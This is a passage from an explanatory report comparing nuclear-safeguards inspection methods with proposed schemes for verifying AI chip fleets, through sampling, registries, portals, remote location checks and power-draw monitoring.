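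For declared cylinders, the operator also agrees to keep each one on site for a fixed time, so that inspectors have a fair chance of finding it there. In their 2006 paper, Boyer and colleagues calculated four schedules that each give about a 50% chance of detecting falsified cylinders at a plant of 1 million SWU:

| Random inspections a year | Days the operator holds each cylinder |
| --- | --- |
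| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

The holding time and the number of visits multiply to about 200 in every row, so halving the holding time roughly doubles the number of visits. Boyer and colleagues recommended 10 to 14 inspections to balance the operators' wish to ship their product against the IAEA's wish to save on travel.

To detect undeclared feed, the mailbox also has to list every cylinder connected to the plant, with its number, its position and the times of connection and disconnection. An inspector who finds a connected cylinder that is not on the list has found the misuse directly, without measuring any uranium. In the paper's example, the operator has concealed a fifth of the capacity of a 1 million SWU plant. He needs 19 days to produce 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium, and he avoids the 14 days of the annual inventory, when he knows that inspectors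 will be there. That leaves 351 days, and r random inspections detect him with a probability of

1 − (1 − 19/351)^r.

Thirteen inspections a year give just over a 50% chance of detecting this kind of production, and a 95% chance would take 54, more than one a week. In 2006 the IAEA was already visiting such plants up to 17 to 21 times a year, but had no means of detecting it. Inspectors would have achieved more with fewer visits if they had come on random dates with a list to check.

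Concealing less capacity doesn't help the operator, because the extra cylinders stay connected for longer. With 5% of the same plant, he would need about 74 days, and 13 inspections would catch him 95% of the time. But with a fifth of a 5 million SWU plant, he would produce the 75 kg in about four days. Thirteen inspections would catch him only 14% of the time, and a 50% chance would take 61 inspections. Random inspections can detect what the material balance misses, but they also become less effective as plants grow.

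The formula also assumes that the operator can't disconnect the extra cylinders between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival. Boyer and colleagues propose preventing this with cameras at the connection points, which the IAEA could switch on when it announces the visit. The agency had begun to use cameras in these areas by December 2015, according to PNNL (2015).

Kumakura's *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* describes the regular use of mailboxes and random inspections at Japanese factories that make low enriched fuel. The IAEA has included both in its model approach for enrichment plants. If the cameras at those plants ran continuously, inspectors could compare the connections with the mailbox for every day, not just the days they visit. The four-day misuse at the large plant would then always be recorded, and detecting it would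 depend on a person or software noticing the extra cylinder.

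## Sampling a fleet of a million AI chips

At an enrichment plant, inspectors can verify every cylinder on the operator's list and still miss uranium that the operator never recorded. Sampling AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models, would have the same weakness. Inspectors would draw the sample from a declared list, so it could not include a chip that the owner left off.

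International inspections of AI chips have only been proposed, so there is no inspection record like those from Rokkasho and THORP, and the cases below are calculations.

### What is known of the stock

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used them in *How to Catch a GPU* to examine how much hardware a verifier could find. They count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The sites Epoch had identified held only about 15% of the total.

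These figures measure computing power, although Koopmanschap and Barten refer to chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit, the H100-equivalent, as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips may be quite different.

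The 15% figure is out of date. It probably comes from November 2025, when Epoch AI launched its database with 13 large American sites holding about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 78%. By the end of that month, it listed 99 sites. A fleet of a million H100-equivalents can fit on a single site. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.48 million, and Stargate Abilene in Texas had about 1.02 million, according to Epoch AI.

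Epoch derives its totals from company revenues, prices and disclosures. Most of its uncertainty intervals span a factor of about two, and single corrections can be large. In March 2026 it cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales. In April it found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip owners. Such estimates are useful for research, but a verifier could use them only to notice a very large omission from the owners' declarations.

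Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Satellite images can lower that limit because they reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. In the test behind this figure, software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000 figure is optimistic for some designs. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside and can house tens of thousands of chips.

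### How many missing chips matter

A significant quantity of plutonium is based on how much a bomb requires. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent quantity for chips, meaning the number whose removal a verifier must be able to detect. The candidates in published proposals are limits on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run (FLOP), the operations a cluster can perform per second, or the number of chips in one place.

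*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest candidate. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The training limits are deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting them too high could be disastrous.

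The cluster limit fits these training limits, because a cluster at the limit could break the main ban only after one or two years of uninterrupted work. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations and less than four days to perform 10²². At half speed, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, these times double.

Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate two other proposals with much higher limits. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would license clusters above 10¹⁷ operations per second and ban those above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both thresholds ten times higher. Both proposals would also ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster running at the highest permitted speed would reach that total in about 116 days under Aguirre's proposal and in just over three years under *A Narrow Path*.

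The table converts the speed limits into H100s at their 8-bit speed. If the proposals mean 16-bit operations, the number of chips roughly doubles.

| Candidate quantity of concern | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster limit in Scher and colleagues | 16 | 1 year |
| Licensing level in *A Narrow Path* | 51 | 116 days |
| Licensing level in *Keep the Future Human* | 506 | 12 days |
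| Ban in *A Narrow Path* | 5,054 | 28 hours |
| Smallest site that satellites reliably find | 10,000 | 14 hours |
| Ban in *Keep the Future Human* | 50,531 | 3 hours |

The 10,000 in the table is based on what a verifier can find, not on what is dangerous. It is still relevant to choosing a quantity of concern, because if a verifier cannot rule out undeclared sites with several thousand chips, proving that no 16 chips have left the declared racks adds little. A quantity of 16 becomes more useful once inspectors have found the existing stock and can follow new chips from the factory, because a secret cluster would then have to get its chips from the declared fleet. A verifier might therefore start with a quantity of concern near 10,000 and lower it later.

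### A random sample from the million

Suppose an owner declares 1,000,000 identical chips, each equal to one H100, and lists their serial numbers and locations. Inspectors draw numbers from the list and go to see whether those chips are there. The sample-size formula used for the cans of plutonium gives:

| Chips missing | Share of the fleet | Sample for 95% detection | Sample for 50% detection |
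| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1% | 300 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,992 | 693 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 29,514 | 6,908 |
| 16 | 0.0016% | 170,750 | 42,397 |

In the store of 4,000 cans, a significant quantity was 0.1% of the stock. Detecting the theft of 0.1% of the chips would take a sample of about 3,000, which is manageable. Detecting the theft of 16 chips takes a much larger sample because 16 is only 0.0016% of a million.

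The sample for 16 chips is about 17% of the fleet, whatever its size, so it grows with the fleet. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. To the extent that this growth comes from additional chips, samples have to grow at the same rate. More powerful chips also increase the share of the fleet that inspectors have to check, because fewer of them make up 16 H100-equivalents.

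Unlike reactor pebbles and dissolved plutonium, chips have serial numbers, so a stolen chip's entry stays on the list and can still be checked at the next inspection. Four yearly samples of about 42,400 would therefore detect the loss of 16 chips with a probability of about 94%, for roughly the same total effort as one sample of 171,000. Repeating the yearly material balance at Rokkasho hardly improved detection.

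Spreading the inspection work over years delays detection, though. According to the earlier table, a diverter with 16 chips needs a year or two to reach 10²⁴ operations, so yearly samples could still find the theft in time, but one with 10,000 chips needs only about 14 hours once they are running. Finding the larger theft takes only 300 checks, but inspectors would have to do it while the diverter is still installing the chips and connecting 10 megawatts of power.

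### One chip from many racks, or sixteen from one

In the plutonium store, the hardest theft to detect was 2 g from each of the 4,000 cans. Chips, however, have to be taken whole, so a diverter who spreads the theft as thinly as possible still takes one chip from each of many racks, and an inspector can see that a rack holds 71 chips instead of 72.

Suppose the fleet is installed in racks of 72 chips, as in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. A million chips fill about 13,900 racks. If somebody takes one chip from each of 10,000 racks, 72% of the racks are missing a chip. An inspector who checks three racks at random then has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.28³) of detecting the theft.

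A diverter is less likely to be detected if they take many chips from few racks. The next table shows how many complete racks inspectors would have to check for a 95% chance of detecting the diversion.

| Chips missing | Racks to check if one chip is gone from each affected rack | Racks to check if the diverter empties as few racks as possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3 | 295 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 2,670 |
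| 100 | 410 | 10,780 |
| 16 | 2,370 | 13,200 |

In the bottom right-hand cell, all 16 chips come from one rack. The inspector has to check 95% of all racks, or about 950,000 chips, to have a 95% probability of including that rack.

Sampling individual chips instead of whole racks avoids most of this extra counting. A random sample of 171,000 chips has the same chance of detecting the theft wherever the 16 chips were taken from. But it almost certainly includes chips from every rack, about 12 on average, so inspectors would still have to visit them all. If they have to visit every rack anyway, they could check 13 randomly chosen positions in each one. This takes about 180,600 checks and detects the theft at least 95% of the time, whether the chips came from one rack or from 16.

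Where positions are visible, inspectors or cameras could count all of them without sampling. A diverter would then have to put something in the emptied positions.

### What it takes to check one chip

The simplest substitute is a dead chip. Chips fail in data centres in normal use, and dead ones look like working ones from the outside. Another substitute is a weaker model. Epoch AI lists the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at about $12,000 and the H100 at $25,000. By Epoch's measure, an H20 has 15% of an H100's computing power. An owner could replace 16 H100s with 16 H20s for about $192,000. The chip count would still be right, but 85% of the computing power in those places would be gone. In a can of nuclear material, a shortfall like this would be called a partial defect.

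A check can therefore go to different depths:

- Looking at the position shows whether something is there.
- Reading the serial number, from a label or through software, exposes a different chip unless somebody has copied the number onto it.
- A cryptographic challenge exposes copies. If the maker has built a secret key into each chip, the inspector sends a random number, and only the chip with the right key can return the correct answer.
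- A timed test calculation exposes dead and weak chips, provided that the answer cannot come from another machine.

A single list does not reveal copied numbers, because the owner declares each number only once. The substitute carries the number in the declared rack while the real chip runs elsewhere under the same number. Comparing lists from different owners would show a duplicate only if somebody declared the second chip. Older chips are also harder to check, since many have no built-in security. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that measurements from outside the chip might fill this gap, but they consider it an open question whether such methods cover every case.

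Splitting the sample between quick and precise checks saves no effort with chips. It did with the cans because a diverter had to tamper with more of them to get past the quick instrument. But 16 good substitutes let a diverter take 16 whole chips, just as 16 empty positions would, so an inspector who wants a 95% chance of detecting substitutes has to apply the deepest check to the entire sample.

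There are no published costs for such inspections, so the following table is illustrative. It assumes five minutes to find a chip and read its number, 30 minutes for a full check with a challenge and a test calculation, and $100 per hour of inspector time.

| Chips missing | Chips to check | Reading numbers only | Full check | Cost of the full check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 300 | 25 hours | 150 hours | $15,000 |
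| 1,000 | 2,992 | 249 hours | 1,496 hours | $150,000 |
| 100 | 29,514 | 2,460 hours | 14,757 hours | $1.5 million |
| 16 | 170,750 | 14,229 hours | 85,375 hours | $8.5 million |

If each inspector works 1,600 hours a year, the full check for 16 chips would occupy 53 inspectors for a year, more than the highest estimate for Rokkasho. But the check would cost $8.5 million, which is 0.03% of the roughly $25 billion price of a million H100s. Cost alone does not rule out even the largest sample, and software that tests many chips at once would make the check much cheaper.

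The burden on the owner may matter more. Running 12 half-hour tests in sequence would put each rack out of use for about six hours, or 0.07% of a year. That is a short time, but a training run can span thousands of chips, and stopping one rack might interrupt the rest. Inspectors would also be working on machines that hold valuable models and customers' data, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan.

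### Where chips start to behave like bulk material

All of this assumes a fixed list of identical chips, each either present or missing. Real fleets don't fully meet these assumptions, so sampling them raises some of the same difficulties as sampling powders and solutions.

One is the unit of account. If a limit refers to H100-equivalents, the number of chips that matters depends on their type. These figures follow from Epoch's conversion rates:

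| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips that make up 16 H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 107 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 | 81 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 51 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.3 | 13 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 7 |

A diverter would take the most powerful chips. Suppose a fleet has 200,000 TPU v7s and 800,000 TPU v5es. If inspectors ignore the difference, they need about 348,000 checks to find seven missing chips in a million. If they sample the two types separately, they need to check about 69,600 of the stronger chips and 29,000 of the weaker ones, fewer than 99,000 in all, and the diverter gains nothing by taking a mix of the two.

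The conversion rates are also uncertain, because they rest on data sheets and real performance can differ. In January 2026 Epoch revised its assumptions about which TPUs Google had received, which raised the estimated number of chips by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%. An inventory kept only in equivalents could change by a third without anyone moving a chip. The count can be ambiguous too. A GB200 NVL72 rack contains 72 B200 chips, but Nvidia packages them in pairs, so another person could count 36. A declaration therefore needs to list physical chips by type and serial number, and inspectors should convert them into equivalents only afterwards.

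Spare parts and failed chips are another weak spot, because chips leave the racks for repair, storage or scrap. Assuming 2% of the example fleet is outside the racks at any time, that is 20,000 chips, more than a thousand times the 16 that matter. Inspectors can sample a storeroom as they would a rack, but they cannot sample chips that the owner has reported as scrapped, because those are no longer on the list. An owner could report working chips as scrap, much as a plutonium operator could overstate his waste. The remedy is for inspectors to see the failed chips before anyone destroys them. Outside estimates would not expose false scrap reports, since Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals.

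Unreadable ID numbers can produce something like measurement error. Suppose that in a full count of the million chips, one in 1,000 cannot be identified for innocent reasons, such as a damaged label or a failed connection. If the failures are independent, inspectors should expect about 1,000 unidentified chips, with a standard deviation of about 32. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 16 dummies on top of these would raise an alarm only about 13% of the time, and a theft would have to reach about 104 chips for a 95% chance of detection. If the expected failure rate is itself uncertain by 10%, the standard deviation rises to about 105 chips. The theft needed for a 95% chance of detection then rises to about 345 chips, and the chance of detecting 16 dummies falls to 7%.

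The arithmetic is the same as for sigma-MUF, but inspectors can resolve unidentified chips one by one, which they could not do with powder in a glovebox. They can take each chip out of the rack and test it. A thousand tests at 30 minutes each take 500 hours. The fleet behaves like bulk material only if inspectors accept an allowance for unexplained cases instead of resolving every one.

Owners also move chips between sites, and new chips can spend weeks or months between delivery and installation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for someone else. On the day of an inspection, two honest parties could therefore both list the same chip, or both leave it out.

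An owner could exploit the same movements. Reading 171,000 serial numbers would take 20 inspectors about 89 working days, and on average the sample would contain fewer than three of the 16 missing chips. If the owner learned which numbers the inspectors had drawn, he would need to bring back only the missing chips in the sample, which would fit in a car. If he returned only half of them, the detection probability would fall from 95% to 76%.

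Inspectors can make this harder by sealing racks during the inspection and revealing each number only once they reach the rack. Three inspectors could read a sample of 300 numbers in little more than a day, leaving the owner little time to react. The larger samples would take months, so inspectors would need a continuous record of every chip's movements over that time.

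## Continuous accounts for AI chips: registries, portals and meters

A sample shows whether chips were in place on the day inspectors looked. To follow a fleet between visits, the owner would record every arrival and departure as it happens, and inspectors could close a balance whenever they want one:

unaccounted chips = opening count + deliveries − removals − closing count.

This is the equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF), measured in chips instead of kilograms. Weekly balances at a plutonium plant are much less useful when the operator can't accurately measure the plutonium inside the plant. Chips are individually numbered, so closing the balance more often doesn't make it less precise. Errors in a chip balance come from missing or false records.

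### Repair and scrap

Suppose an owner replaces 5% of a million chips each year, an illustrative rate. Then 50,000 chips leave for repair or scrap, 50,000 new ones arrive, and the closing count is a million again. If the owner can show what became of 99% of the removed chips, the balance is

1,000,000 + 50,000 − 49,500 − 1,000,000 = 500 chips.

The 500 unresolved cases are 31 times the strictest quantity of concern, 16 chips, but only a twentieth of 10,000. The owner could also book all 50,000 removed chips as scrap and report a balance of zero, but that would not improve the evidence about the 500. To bring the unresolved cases below 16, the owner would have to account for all but about one removal in 3,000.

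In return, inspectors have less work. At 30 minutes per chip, checking every chip that leaves would take 25,000 hours a year, while a single sample large enough to detect 16 missing chips takes about 85,000 hours. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the continuous record, because a chip that has really failed can't respond to a cryptographic challenge. Inspectors would have to identify it by its markings and watch somebody destroy it.

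Continuous accounts would also have to track the chip itself, not the board that carries it. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation of the trade in China, describes independent repair shops that salvage chips from the dead boards of banned processors. An owner can therefore truthfully report a board as dead while its chip still works.

### A registry from factory to destruction

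A registry lists each chip when it is made and records every later change in its owner, location and condition. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. They consider this feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

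Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 such mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Registries were rated "near-term", the second point on the scale, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Tying a registry entry to the silicon itself is harder. One idea is to identify each chip by its tiny manufacturing variations, but Ansari notes that the security and feasibility of this method need more study.

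Deliveries are a weak point in any registry. If a growing fleet takes in 2.3 million chips a year and each spends a month in transit or storage, about 190,000 chips are between factory and rack at any time. A sensible rule would keep the sender responsible until the receiver has read the same serial numbers. The equivalent of the nuclear shipper/receiver difference would then be a list of individual chips to look for.

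The larger error comes from chips that never enter the registry. If world AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip were registered from the first day, registered chips would make up 70% of capacity after one year and 91% after two. The unregistered share would shrink, but the number of unregistered chips would fall only as they wore out.

A recent smuggling case shows how records can fail even when every serial number is on file. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports allegations about servers that Super Micro, an American manufacturer, sold to a company called OBON. Somebody allegedly moved the genuine serial-number stickers onto dummy servers. If so, anyone comparing the stickers with the sales records would have found a perfect match, but that match would not have shown whether the chips were there. A cryptographic challenge would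 have exposed the dummies at once.

Shipping papers can be just as misleading. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with papers that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). At $25,000 per chip, the price used earlier for an H100, that would be about 12,000 chips. Newer chips cost more, so the real number may be lower, but this one case may still have approached the 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably detect.

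Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled differ widely. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia puts diversion "in recent court cases" at less than half of one percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. For 450,000 chips to be less than half of one percent, Nvidia would need more than 90 million processors in service, but it claims only "tens of millions". The figures probably measure different things, since court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found.

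### Monitored entrances and exits

A portal is a controlled doorway where guards or instruments check everything that passes. At a data centre, staff would read the serial number of every chip that enters or leaves, and cameras would cover the loading docks and other exits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a simpler version: inspectors count the chips once, then install cameras to show that declared chips don't leave. They think this could begin immediately if states grant access.

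Inspectors need the cameras as well as the count because the count is out of date as soon as they leave. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the processors at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is under investigation for suspected chip diversion and denies wrongdoing. Even an accurate count could not show whether the same chips were there a month later.

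Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Portals reduce the labour because inspectors check only the chips that enter or leave. In the example fleet, 50,000 chips leave and 50,000 arrive each year, a combined total of about 274 a day. Scher and colleagues also propose gathering existing chips into monitored facilities, which would leave fewer entrances to monitor.

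A portal can misrecord legitimate traffic. If staff fail to record one crossing in 1,000, the books will be wrong for 100 chips a year. Because each chip has a serial number, inspectors can find these mistakes later, when a listed chip is missing or an unlisted one turns up in a rack.

The portal can also miss a chip that somebody carries out deliberately. A detector at the door can pick up radiation from plutonium, but it has no useful signal to pick up from a chip that is switched off, so guards have to search or X-ray what passes. A box of 16 chips passes only once, so the chance of finding it is the chance that a single search succeeds. No published figure gives this chance for a working data centre, where contractors and deliveries pass all day. Inspectors would also have to establish that the building has no other exits. That should be easier in a data centre, which people can walk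 around, than at Rokkasho, where more than 1,000 openings pass through the shielding walls.

### Remote checks of identity and location

A remote check can test whether a chip is still where the registry lists it. A server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge, as an on-site inspector would, and times the reply. The reply identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far it can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. For a server in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, but it doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia, or which building it is in.

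Slow networks make a chip look farther away than it is, so an honest owner may fail to prove a chip's location. A chip in the wrong country can't reply sooner than its distance allows, but Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who stole its secret key could answer in its place. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term and cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Checks built into tamper-resistant hardware still need research and development.

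Nvidia already has such software. Each of its data-centre processors carries a digital certificate from the factory, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program collects readings such as temperature, power draw and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia's servers for checking.

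Nvidia introduced the program in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centres. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Enrolment was voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. At the end of that month, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. CafeF describes the rule as covering all specialised AI cloud companies abroad.

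This is the most advanced chip-tracking system described in the trade press, but it would not suffice for an international agreement. It covers only Nvidia's chips, not those of other companies, such as Google's TPUs. Nvidia also runs the servers that check the answers, and another government would want its own servers, just as inspectors at Rokkasho wanted instruments independent of the operator's.

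The main remaining error is a missed response, which may mean that a chip is broken, in storage, cut off from the network or stolen. If one daily check in 1,000 fails for innocent reasons, a million chips would produce 1,000 failures a day. If inspectors react only after three failures in a row, and the failures are independent, they should see a false alarm about once in 1,000 days. But a network fault can cut off a whole site for three days, and chips in storage go months without responding, so inspectors would still have to visit the storerooms.

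### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. It would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. The act had not become law at that point, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

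In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account is second-hand, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. But the company's decision two weeks later to impose its own software on foreign customers makes his account easier to believe.

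*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would give the government up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent to foreign countries or transferred within them. "Periodic" audits or inventories at the buyer's site would count, as would location signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners can prepare for periodic inspections, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Experience with enrichment plants supports her, although the word "periodic" would still allow the government to choose random dates.

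The act would have a more basic gap as an account of the world's chips, because it would omit those that stay in the United States.

### Possession and use

Registries, portals and location checks establish who has a chip and where it is, but not what it is doing. Unlike whole chips, chip time can be diverted in small amounts from every item, much as a thief could take 2 g from every can of nuclear material. An owner who diverts a thousandth of every chip's time in a fleet of a million gains the equivalent of 1,000 chips. No chip moves, so the chip inventory still balances, just as an enrichment plant's material balance stays intact when the plant enriches undeclared uranium.

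Scher and Thiergart describe a form of "compute accounting" to deal with this. A data centre keeps a record of what its chips do, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the owner then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unverified for a prohibited training run. A million chips provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. The table shows how accurately inspectors would have to account for them to detect one prohibited run with 95% probability, assuming H100s working at full rated speed:

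| Size of training run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the fleet's year | Largest tolerable error (one standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ operations | 140,000 | 0.0016% | 0.0005% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1.4 million | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| 10²⁶ operations | 14 million | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 140 million | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The first row shows the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, and the last shows the limit in the two more permissive proposals. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ as its threshold for models with systemic risk. At half speed, the tolerable error doubles. Inspectors would need about the accuracy that the IAEA expects of a plutonium fuel factory for the highest limit, and a thousand times more accuracy for the lowest.

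A counter on the chip would be the most direct meter. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence against a dishonest owner, because software can access them and their designers built them to find faults. Tamper-resistant counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

Inspectors could instead measure from outside, by putting a meter that the owner does not control on the power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that such a meter could rule out little hidden work. The energy needed per operation varies with the type of work, so the same reading is compatible with very different amounts of computation. In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the largest amount of hidden work that power readings could miss was between 0.41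 and 1.16 times what the chip could do in its declared mode, so the meter alone might fail to rule out a whole chip's worth of hidden work.

The upper bound falls to 0.34 if inspectors can rerun the declared work on their own hardware, and to 0.059 with further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's state. Rerunning helps only if inspectors also know how fast the chip was running, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for observing this is ready for use.

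They leave open what the bound would be for a whole data centre. If a bound of 0.059 applied to a million H100s, the meters could miss the work of 59,000 of them, enough to reach 10²⁷ operations in about 100 days. These figures are worst cases, so they can't be compared directly with the standard deviations in the table, but they are far from the accuracy that even the highest limit requires.

Limiting communication between chips might make some of this measurement unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart suggest capping the data that can pass in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. The cap would let the group answer users' questions but not train efficiently with other groups, which would make it harder to combine small shares of chip time from many places. It would not prevent training within a group, and better methods for distributed training could make it less effective.

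### A hundred thousand alarms an hour

A power meter may be better at showing that a chip is doing the wrong kind of work than at showing how much work it does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November on one Nvidia H200. He fitted a detector to recordings of the chip's current during permitted work and while idle. The detector raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles those recordings. It caught all 188 episodes of training during declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

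It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a million chips would produce about 114,000 false alarms an hour. If each took an inspector 30 minutes, about 57,000 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times. Limiting the million chips to one false alarm a day would require each chip to average about 2,700 years between false alarms.

One alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely, though. If alarms occur independently, the 90% interval for a million chips runs from about 6,000 to 540,000 alarms an hour. The alarm also came during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. The chip spent only 0.475 hours on declared inference, the work of answering requests. It raised no alarm in that time, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of up to 6.3 an hour per chip. A busy fleet could therefore have a much higher alarm rate than the headline figure.

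The test also used only one small model, while a commercial data centre runs many models under changing loads, and the monitor needs recordings of every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Other flaws in the recordings can stop the monitor from raising an alarm when it should. He therefore recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made and regularly run a known training workload to check that the monitor responds.

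Inspectors could reduce the burden by pooling alarms, for example by investigating a rack of 72 chips only if at least seven of its chips raise an alarm in the same minute. With Kimpson's rate and independent alarms, the 13,900 racks of the example fleet would produce about one false alarm a year. But this rule would miss training on six or fewer chips in a rack.

The assumption that chips trigger alarms independently is again doubtful. Chips in a rack share a power supply and often work on the same job, so a software update could set off alarms for all 72 at once. One such event per rack per year would produce about 38 rack alarms a day. Owners could announce planned changes in advance, and inspectors could treat announced events differently from unexplained ones, but inspectors would have to verify the announcements.

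Pooling alarms over time suits slower misuse. False alarms in the test took up at most about 0.1% of idle time, whereas a chip that trains for hours should be in alarm for most of that time. Inspectors could add up each chip's time in alarm and investigate when the total gets too large, as Page's test does with material balances. Sixteen chips would need a year or more to reach 10²⁴ operations, which gives inspectors time to wait, but a thousand chips would get there in less than six days.
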